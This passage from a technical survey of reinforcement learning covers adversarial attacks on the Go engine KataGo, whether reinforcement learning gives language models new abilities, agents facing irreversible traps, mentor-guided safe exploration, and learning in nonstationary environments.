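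The second opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo's search examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough for superhuman play. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when the search examined ten million positions per move. The opponent loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing Go well.

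In these games KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the end, often until the move before the capture. A human expert learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

A likely explanation is that self-play rarely produced such rings, so training did little to correct the value estimates for them. The first repair supports this explanation. KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from ring positions, and the opponent's wins fell to 0 out of 50 against one of the newer networks. But when Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

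Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more thorough repairs. They examined later versions of KataGo that had trained on more ring positions. They also alternated nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against it. Finally, they trained a new program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, to check whether the original network design caused the problem. Newly trained attackers beat all of them:

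| Defence | Defender's search (positions per move) | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

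The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. The separately trained attacker won only 4 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, but that attacker had used less than 5 percent of the defender's computation. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

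All the attackers in the table used rings, varying their size and shape in ways that people handle easily. The defended programs had seen many rings and still misjudged new variants, so the problem wasn't only a lack of examples, but also that the networks generalised poorly from the ones they had. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play itself is a likely cause, since an agent that meets only an opponent identical to itself may never have to discover what it is missing. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

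### Whether language models learn new abilities

The same difficulty arises when developers train language models on problems with checkable answers. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group are wrong, none scores above the group average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, only about one group in 6,250 will contain a correct answer. *POPE* (2026) reports that training stalls on problems with almost no successful attempts, even with large batches or longer runs.

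*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model anything it couldn't already do. It used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A trained model can score higher than the original model, called the base model, when each gets one attempt, but lower when each gets many. For example, suppose the base model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second.

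| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The researchers also read one base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that it answered correctly at least once. They found a valid solution to 24, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success.

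Other studies support this result. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found that more questions lost a verified solution through training than gained one. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models token by token and found that training mostly reorders tokens the base model already considered plausible. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. Longer training also improved reasoning somewhat, but better answer formatting had a much larger effect.

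By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts in experiments by Yue and colleagues. The trained model could learn from exploration the stronger model had already done, much as a Q-learning agent can learn from data it did not collect.

There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built programming puzzles in an invented language. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions produced no improvement. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and stalled, with complete solutions still below 0.01 percent. When they switched back to rewarding only complete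 solutions, success stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

With partial credit, the model had learned to occasionally produce complete solutions, which the ordinary reward could then reinforce. A researcher who stopped 400 steps after the switch would have concluded that the method had failed. But the partial credit was extra information from the designers, and such information isn't available for many tasks.

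Results for models that use tools are less clear. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. They gave the base model and the trained model 64 attempts each at every problem. On 100 questions that required one search to build on another, the trained model solved five that the base model never solved, and failed on one that the base model solved. They conclude that training extended what the model could do, but the numbers are small for that claim because a few results can change by chance. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, the trained model solved three that the base model never solved and failed on three that the base model solved.

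*KARL* (2026) reports that another search model scored higher with two attempts after training than with sixteen before training. The improvement is large, but the model might have matched that score without training if given more attempts. The base models studied by Yue and colleagues often needed many more than sixteen to match their trained versions.

The choice of model may also explain part of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues worked mainly with Alibaba's Qwen models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compared Qwen with Llama and Gemma models and found that Qwen mainly sharpened existing behavior, while the others showed signs of discovering new behavior. About two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop writing after giving an answer.

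Experiments have had mixed results on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. The models then learned the combination through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chains of algebra problems. Models that had seen worked examples with two parts learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five parts. Models without those examples didn't improve at all, although they could solve each part separately.

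Qu argues that the effect of training depends on whether the base model has the component skills and whether it produces a complete solution often enough for training to find one. In tests on three small models, some versions that performed every component reliably still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the components made complete solutions possible, and reinforcement learning then improved the models substantially. Qu also notes that no finite number of attempts can distinguish a solution with zero probability from one that is very rare. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researchers can make.

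## Irreversible actions

KataGo can start a new game after losing a ring of stones, and a seller who has settled on the wrong price can still change it, so more exploration would help to correct the estimates in both cases. A robot vacuum cleaner that rolls down a staircase can't climb back up, so it will never again collect data about the floor above. The bottom of the staircase is a trap, a state from which the agent can never regain the return it could have had before. Not every irreversible step leads to a trap. In the earlier example, the agent could never go back from B to A, but B was the better state.

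### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two doors, and whichever one it goes through locks behind it. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door leads to 0 at every step forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before it chooses. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a nearly identical pair of worlds.

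With $\gamma = 0.9$, the good door is worth 10. An agent that picks the left door with probability $p$ has an expected return of $10p$ in the first world and $10(1-p)$ in the second. These add up to 10, so the expected return is 5 or less in at least one world. Learning can't improve on this, because the agent makes its only important choice before it has any data. Theorists often measure such losses as regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than if it had followed the best policy from the start. Over $T$ steps without discounting, the expected regret is at least $T/2$ in at least one of the two worlds, so the average loss per step there is at least $1/2$, however large $T$ is.

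Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with an estimate of 0 for both doors and picks the bad one. Like the agent that always stayed in state A, it never sees a prediction error, although its estimate for the other door is too low by 10. But this agent can't go back and try the other door. An agent that knew it was in one of these two worlds could work out from the first reward that the other door was worth 10. Its value function would then be exactly right, but it could no longer choose that door.

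This doesn't contradict the Q-learning theorem, which requires infinitely many updates for every action in every state. But an agent that tries to meet this requirement near a trap is certain to fall in. Suppose the robot's estimates already favour the level floor over the staircase, and it chooses between the two at random on a tenth of its visits. It then falls on 5 percent of visits and has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 100 of them. Reducing exploration gradually only delays the fall. If the robot explores with probability $0.9/n$ on its $n$th visit, which satisfies the convergence theorem for SARSA, its chance of still being upstairs after a million visits is about 1 in 800, and that chance approaches zero as visits continue. With the faster schedule $0.9/n^2$, the robot has a 41 percent chance of never falling, because that is its chance of never trying the staircase.

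### Resets and finite diameters

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume there are no traps. They often do this by assuming that the agent works in episodes and returns to the start after each one. In a simulator, a developer can put a robot back at the top of the stairs thousands of times, and Q-learning will learn the value of rolling down them as accurately as any other value. But Kosoy notes that a simulation of surgery or an expensive spacecraft may not reflect all the intricacies of the physical world. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations in deployment that its training didn't cover.

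Some theorists allow traps, which are states the agent can't escape, but change the measure of success. In each episode, they compare the agent with the best policy starting from the state its earlier actions left it in. By this measure, a robot that has fallen down the stairs and can't get back up accumulates no further regret for having fallen.

The other common assumption is a finite diameter. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from any state to any other, if it takes the quickest route:

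$$D = \max_{s \neq s'}\; \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s'\big]$$

The diameter is 2 for the three corridor positions without the dock and infinite for the two rooms behind the doors, because no policy leads from one room to the other.

In 2010 Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved a well-known regret bound for an algorithm called UCRL2. The algorithm keeps track of all the MDPs that fit its data reasonably well and follows the best policy for the most favourable of them. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) restates the bound. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's average reward over $T$ steps falls short of the best long-run average by at most

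$$34\,D\,S\,\sqrt{\frac{A\,\ln(T/\delta)}{T}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The agent doesn't need to know $D$. For the corridor positions and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound drops below 0.1 after about 180 million steps. It is a worst-case figure, and doubling the diameter roughly quadruples it.

The diameter appears in the bound because it limits how much reward a mistake can lose. If the agent can get from any state to any other in $D$ steps on average, a wrong move loses at most about $D$ in reward. When $D$ is infinite, the bound guarantees nothing. UCRL2 would also handle the two doors badly, because it treats every unfamiliar door as the one that leads to permanent reward.

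Later work improved the bound but kept the assumption. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) reduces the bound on total regret from the order of $DS\sqrt{AT}$ to $\sqrt{DSAT}$, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. With a diameter of 10 and 100 states, the new bound is about 32 times smaller.

Even a harmless one-way step makes the diameter infinite. If the robot starts in its packaging and can never get back into it, the original bound is useless, although the robot has lost nothing. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) solves this problem with an algorithm whose regret depends on the diameter of the part of the environment where every state can reach every other. The result still assumes that there is only one such part and that the agent ends up there whatever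 it does, so it doesn't cover the case of the two doors.

### Agents for any computable environment

A finite table of states is a poor model of the world, so some theorists ask what an agent could learn if it assumed only that a computer program, possibly one using random numbers, could generate its environment.

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI gives every computable environment $\nu$ a prior probability $w(\nu)$, usually higher for simpler environments. It predicts observations and rewards $e$ from its actions $a$ by averaging over all of them:

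$$\xi(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$$

AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected return under this average, assuming it will keep choosing actions this way. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) calls it the gold standard for decisions in unknown environments.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed two definitions of eventual success. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has done and observed before step $t$. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

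$$V^*(h_t) - V_\pi(h_t) \;\to\; 0$$

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over all steps so far goes to zero. Such an agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of time it spends on them goes to zero.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it isn't, because it eventually stops exploring, much as Rothschild's seller does.

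Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a small version. One action always pays 0.5. A second action pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the possibility that the second action never starts paying, 1/4 to its paying from the first step, 1/12 to its starting at the next, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, taking the first action for ever is worth 5. Trying the second action once at the start is worth at least

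$$0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 5 = 5.875$$

so the agent explores. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 4.55, and the agent never makes one. If the action starts paying at step 150, the agent will collect half of the available reward for the rest of time.

To do better, an agent has to explore even when it expects exploration to lower its return. Thompson sampling (the posterior sampling described earlier) does this. The probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent draws it infinitely often and becomes familiar with the best policy. If another policy looks better in a false environment, the agent discovers the error when it tries that policy. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal in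 all computable environments.

Jan Leike and colleagues (2016) needed a further assumption, which they called recoverability, to show that Thompson sampling's average regret from the start goes to zero. In a recoverable environment, however badly the agent has behaved, the best return it can still get eventually approaches what it would have been if the agent had always acted optimally. The two-door environment violates this assumption.

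Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can achieve strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments with any computable discounting. Their argument can be illustrated with two actions, "up", which gives a reward of 0.5, and "down", which gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going down three times in a row forgoes 1.355 in discounted reward, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop doing it. Suppose a second environment is identical up to that point, but from then on three consecutive "down" moves unlock a reward of 1 at every later step. Unlocking it has a discounted value of 7.29, compared with 5 for always going up. The agent never discovers this reward because its experience is the same in both environments.

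This argument need not apply to an agent that chooses at random. If the agent goes down with probability $1/\ln t$ at each step $t$, the expected reward lost to future exploration shrinks to zero. But the sum of $(1/\ln t)^3$ is infinite, so the agent will go down three times in a row infinitely often. This schedule isn't enough for every environment. An opportunity might arise only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent's random moves could miss it.

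*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that considers exploratory expeditions of every length and is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. Its prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so its exploration fades as it learns. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided that its effective horizon, the number of future steps that matter to it, stays bounded.

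### Why thorough exploration leads to ruin

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. Behind the bad door, the best available return is 0 and the agent's return is also 0, so the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent that deliberately walked into an inescapable "hell" would satisfy their definitions, and they considered this an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps.

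Cohen and colleagues studied strongly asymptotically optimal agents in environments where the agent's expected return never approaches the maximum possible, a condition they call "No Heaven". They proved that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will be either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

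The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent has pressed a red button 20 times with bad results. Some computable environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 21st press. If the agent keeps encountering the button but never presses it again, it keeps missing that reward, so it isn't optimal in that environment. It must therefore press a 21st time, and the same argument then applies to the 22nd. The argument covers every computable plan of any fixed length, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The "No Heaven" assumption is necessary because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has almost nothing to gain from the button.

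Suppose a plan has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time the agent carries it out. The chance of surviving $N$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 1,000, an agent that makes 10,000 attempts has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving. Since the agent never stops making attempts, its chance of surviving goes to zero unless opportunities for the plan stop arising. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it covers only events that stay accessible for a positive share of the time.

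The severity of the second outcome depends on what counts as incapacitation. A robot whose owner installs a stair gate can no longer reach the staircase, but it can still clean the floor. Cohen and colleagues accept that a chess program isn't incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself, but they argue that a capable agent in the real world would lose most of its abilities if it lost every means of self-destruction. This is plausible, because almost any powerful tool can also do fatal damage, but it is a judgement about the world and not part of the proof.

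The theorem also sets no time limit, and it applies only to agents that approach optimality in every computable environment. AIXI doesn't, so it can survive by ceasing to explore, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable behavior. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. Their result formally supports Turner's remark that an agent that tried every action would kill itself, but it also shows that an agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee of approaching optimality.

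### An agent without a world model

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, the first agent in this line of research that doesn't use a model of the environment. AIQI uses its history to predict the future return of each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but at a small fixed rate it chooses at random. Kim and Lee proved that its return eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best available.

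Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the margin is a tenth of the possible range of returns. The theorem then requires an exploration rate of at most 1 in 1,000, predictions that cover the next 66 steps, and at least 1,000 levels for distinguishing returns. With two actions, the proof applies only once the error in AIQI's predicted probabilities is below $10^{-100}$. The proof is therefore not useful for predicting how an agent would perform in practice.

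Bayesian agents usually need to assume that the true environment is among those they consider, which is called having a grain of truth. AIQI predicts returns instead of environments, so its version of the assumption is that its list of predictors includes the true distribution of returns under its own policy. This condition is circular because the policy depends on the predictions. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that use the same device.

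AIQI's guarantee also applies only from the state the agent has already reached. With two actions and an exploration rate of 1 in 1,000, a robot that passes a staircase at every time step will roll down it after 2,000 time steps on average, even if it correctly predicts that this is a bad idea. AIQI has no guarantee when it learns from someone else's cautious behavior either. Kim and Lee proved that it can fail when another policy generates its history, because it then learns that policy's returns instead of its own.

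### Following a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee usually takes the action with the highest expected return under its current beliefs, as AIXI does. At each step it may instead let the mentor choose, and it is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy. If its prior contains 20 bits of uncertainty, it can't expect to gain a full bit more than 20 times, so it defers to the mentor less and less often.

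Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor goes to zero, and that Mentee's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. Mentee's predictions become accurate for both the mentor's policy and its own. They may still be wrong about actions that neither takes, but Mentee no longer needs to try those actions. The mentor must be trusted not to explore recklessly, but doesn't have to be an expert at earning reward.

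An approximation of Mentee was tested in 10-by-10 grids. Some cells gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and others were traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than the mentor, Inq, Thompson sampling and another information-seeking agent, while deferring to the mentor on about 7 percent of its steps. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

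But the guarantee makes only Mentee's exploration safe. Between consultations, Mentee acts on its own beliefs, and if they are wrong it may enter a trap. The comparison with the mentor also starts from Mentee's current position, so a trapped Mentee does as well as the mentor would in the same trap.

### Pessimism and delegation

Cohen and Hutter addressed the first of these weaknesses in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent keeps a set of environments it still considers credible and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It also consults a mentor. If the agent is pessimistic enough, and its models meet certain conditions, it will with high probability avoid causing any kind of event that has never happened before, even if the designers can't specify which events they fear.

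Pessimism can lead an agent to forgo reward. Suppose the agent with the two doors can also stay in the hallway for a reward of 0.1 per step, which makes staying worth 1. Each door is worth 5 on average, so an agent that maximises expected return will choose a door. A pessimistic agent values each door at 0, its result in the worse world, and stays. It gets 9 less than it would from the better door, and it will never learn which door that was unless the mentor shows it. Considering more environments makes the agent safer but also more likely to do nothing useful. According to Plaut and colleagues, the guarantee on reward again disregards the agent's earlier mistakes.

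Kosoy's method, delegation, has a guarantee that applies from the first step. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how an advisor behaves in it. The agent repeatedly samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it lets the advisor act and learns from the result.

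The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action in every state. It can otherwise be incompetent, and the agent can learn to do much better. For a horizon of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the agent's regret grows in proportion to $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations to $H^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 out of a possible 10,000, with ten delegations.

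If the number of hypotheses doubles, the horizon has to be about 64 times as long to keep the same bound on relative regret. The agent must also know the discount factor in advance. It drops hypotheses once they become improbable enough, so it has a small chance of dropping the true one and then making a fatal mistake.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

If the number of states is finite, an agent could eventually ask about each one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that when nearly every situation is new, the agent needs some way to decide when to ask. That paper dealt only with avoiding disaster, but Plaut and colleagues extended the method to earning reward.

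Their agent learns to predict the mentor's actions, partly from questions it asks at random times. When it has predicted an action for the current state, it looks for the most similar state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that state is close enough, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks. This relies on an assumption they call local generalization. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and $m(s)$ is the mentor's action, then

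$$\big|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

The assumption is that following advice the mentor gave for a similar state reduces safety by an amount at most proportional to the distance between the states. Without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general.

Suppose a single number describes each state and the agent will act for a million steps. The method sets the distance threshold at 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 wrong predictions without asking for help. Each adds at most about 0.001 to the probability of catastrophe, for a total of about 0.03. As the horizon grows, the agent makes more mistakes, but the threshold shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows, so the total risk goes to zero.

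Plaut and colleagues compare the agent and the mentor from the same starting state. If the mentor goes through the good door and the agent goes through the bad one, the agent's regret is nearly $T$, the length of the run. They prove that both the regret and the number of questions the agent asks still grow more slowly than $T$. They believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with traps and infinitely many states. The agent doesn't need to observe rewards or estimate values, because it only has to predict what the mentor would do. It can therefore match a mediocre mentor but has no guarantee of surpassing one.

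The growth rate is $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving out constants and logarithms gives these figures:

| Dimensions | Growth of regret and questions | Steps until the average per step falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | $10^4$ |
| 2 | $T^{5/6}$ | $10^6$ |
| 10 | $T^{21/22}$ | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | $T^{201/202}$ | $10^{202}$ |

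An agent needs many questions to cover a space with many dimensions, though Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples would reduce the number considerably. They acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, but detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably remains an open problem for neural networks, so an agent could mistake a new situation for a familiar one and not ask for help.

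A mentor may not always be available, so Plaut and colleagues would also like agents to learn caution from mistakes they survive, as a person does after food poisoning. Their model cannot represent this kind of learning.

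## Nonstationary environments

Even if the robot vacuum cleaner learned every optimal value in its corridor and never went near a staircase, it could still act badly after its owner moved the dock from beyond C to the other end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal values at A, B and C would change from 0.81, 0.9 and 1 to 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The robot's estimate for B would still be correct, but from B it would roll toward C, away from the dock.

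An environment is nonstationary if its rewards or transition rules change over time. The Q-learning convergence theorem assumes that they stay fixed. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) proves that Q-learning with a table still converges with probability 1 if the environment's difference from a fixed MDP shrinks to zero in a suitable way. If the changes continue, the estimates have no fixed values to converge to, and the question becomes how closely they can follow the changing values.

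### Following a moving value

The convergence theorem requires learning rates that shrink towards zero, which make the agent adapt more and more slowly. Suppose an action has given a reward of 0 on each of its first 10,000 trials and gives 1 from then on. With a rate of $1/n$, the estimate is the average of all the rewards, so it takes another 10,000 trials to reach 0.5. With a constant rate of 0.01, the estimate reaches 0.5 after 69 trials.

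A constant rate has its own cost, because the estimate never stops reacting to noise. Suppose an action's true value takes a random step with variance $q$ after every trial, and each payoff equals the true value plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. An update with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the old error by $1-\eta$ and adds $\eta$ times the noise, and then the value drifts. Once the average squared error $P$ has settled, it must satisfy

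$$P = (1-\eta)^2 P + \eta^2\sigma^2 + q$$

Solving for $P$ and dropping a term that is negligible for small $\eta$ gives

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2}\Big(\eta\,\sigma^2 + \frac{q}{\eta}\Big)$$

A high rate lets in too much noise and a low rate leaves the estimate too far behind. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $q = 0.0001$:

| Learning rate | Squared error from noise | Squared error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
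| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0505 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0505 |

The best learning rate is $\sqrt{q}/\sigma = 0.01$. It leaves an average squared error of about 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1, however long the agent learns. If the noise and the drift are normally distributed, the Kalman filter is optimal and its learning rate converges to almost exactly this value, so no other method can do noticeably better.

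With a learning rate of $1/n$, the squared error is about $\sigma^2/n + qn/3$. It falls to 0.012 after 173 trials, then rises to 33 by the millionth.

TD learning adapts more slowly to changes in values that depend on later rewards. In the value iteration example, state B gives a reward of 2 at every step and has a value of 20 with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the reward drops to 1, the true value drops to 10. TD learning with a rate of 0.01 multiplies the error by $1 - 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.999$ per update, because the target contains the outdated estimate. Halving the error takes 693 updates, compared with 69 for a value that depends only on the immediate reward.

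### Dynamic regret and variation budgets

An agent that chooses between several options needs a suitable standard of comparison when the best option keeps changing. Suppose one option pays 1 in summer and 0 in winter, and another does the reverse. The best single option averages 0.5, while an agent that switched with the seasons would get 1. Dynamic regret compares the agent with whatever is best at each moment. If $\mu_t^*$ is the highest expected payoff at step $t$ and $\mu_t$ is that of the option the agent chose, then dynamic regret over $T$ steps is the expected value of

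$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu_t^* - \mu_t\big)$$

How small it can be depends on how much the payoffs change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measured this with a variation budget $V_T$. At every step they took the largest change in any option's expected payoff, and they required these changes to add up to no more than $V_T$. The payoffs can drift slowly or jump, as long as the total stays within the budget. For $K$ options with payoffs between 0 and 1, the best achievable regret in the worst case is of the order

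$$(K V_T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

apart from a factor that is logarithmic in $K$.

No method can beat this rate against an opponent who controls the rewards. With a budget of 1 for a million steps, the opponent can divide the run into 100 blocks of 10,000 steps. In each block, one option, drawn at random, has an average reward of 0.51 and the others average 0.5. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes on the order of $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ trials, so by the time the agent could know which option is better, the opponent has drawn a new one. The agent therefore loses about 0.01 per step for the whole run.

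The average loss per step is of the order $(K V_T/T)^{1/3}$, so it goes to zero whenever $V_T/T$ does. If the budget $V_T$ stays fixed, making the run a thousand times longer cuts the average loss to a tenth. If the payoffs keep changing at a constant average rate, $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and in the worst case the average loss does not go to zero.

Besbes and colleagues matched the lower bound, up to the logarithmic factor, with an algorithm that periodically discards what it has learned and restarts. With two options, a million steps and a budget of 1, it restarts about every 11,000 steps. In their simulations with two options and a fixed budget of 3, regret grew approximately as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted exponent of 2/3. When the budget grew as $T^{0.9}$, the exponent was 1.00, slightly above the predicted 0.97. In *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, Wei and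 Srivastava (2021) found that restarting, averaging over a recent window and gradually reducing the weight of older payoffs all achieve the best order of regret.

A variation budget can overstate how hard a problem is. If ten options' payoffs rise and fall together but the same option is always best, the variation can be large even though the agent has nothing new to learn. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) gives a method for $K$ options over $T$ rounds whose regret is of order $\sqrt{KT(S+1)}$, ignoring logarithms, where $S$ is the number of times the best option changes. The agent doesn't need to know $S$.

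### Changing transition rules

In an MDP, the transition probabilities can change as well as the rewards. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, gave each its own budget, $B_r$ and $B_p$. For an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, they proved that the average loss per step over $T$ steps is at most of the order

$$S^{2/3}\sqrt{A}\;D_{\max}\,\Big(\frac{B_r+B_p}{T}\Big)^{1/4}$$

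ignoring logarithms. The bound requires the MDP in force at each moment to have a diameter of at most $D_{\max}$, so it excludes traps. With fixed budgets, the average loss shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, and a run has to be 10,000 times as long to cut it to a tenth.

Forgetting old data, which works for a choice between options, can fail in an MDP. Suppose a room has two doors, and only one is open each day. An agent that tries the left door one day and the right door the next, and finds each closed, would conclude that there is no way out, although the other door was open each time. Cheung and colleagues proved that an agent averaging over its last $W$ steps can estimate a model with a diameter on the order of $W$, even if every MDP it has faced has a small diameter. They corrected this by having the agent consider a wider range of models than its data support, including some in which the doors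 open more easily.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, improved the rate. Their method, MASTER, takes an algorithm designed for a fixed environment and schedules many copies of it at random, some for short periods and some for long ones. It always follows the active copy with the shortest period. The short runs detect large changes quickly, and the long ones detect small changes that need more data. If the environment changes $L$ times by a total amount $\Delta$, the regret is of the order

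$$\min\big\{\sqrt{LT},\;\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}\big\}$$

ignoring logarithms and terms that don't depend on the amount of change. This is the best possible rate even for an agent that knows $L$ and $\Delta$ in advance, and MASTER usually needs to know neither. The exception is an MDP without episodes, where it must know either the largest diameter or the amount of change. Without that knowledge, the regret increases by a term of order $T^{3/4}$.

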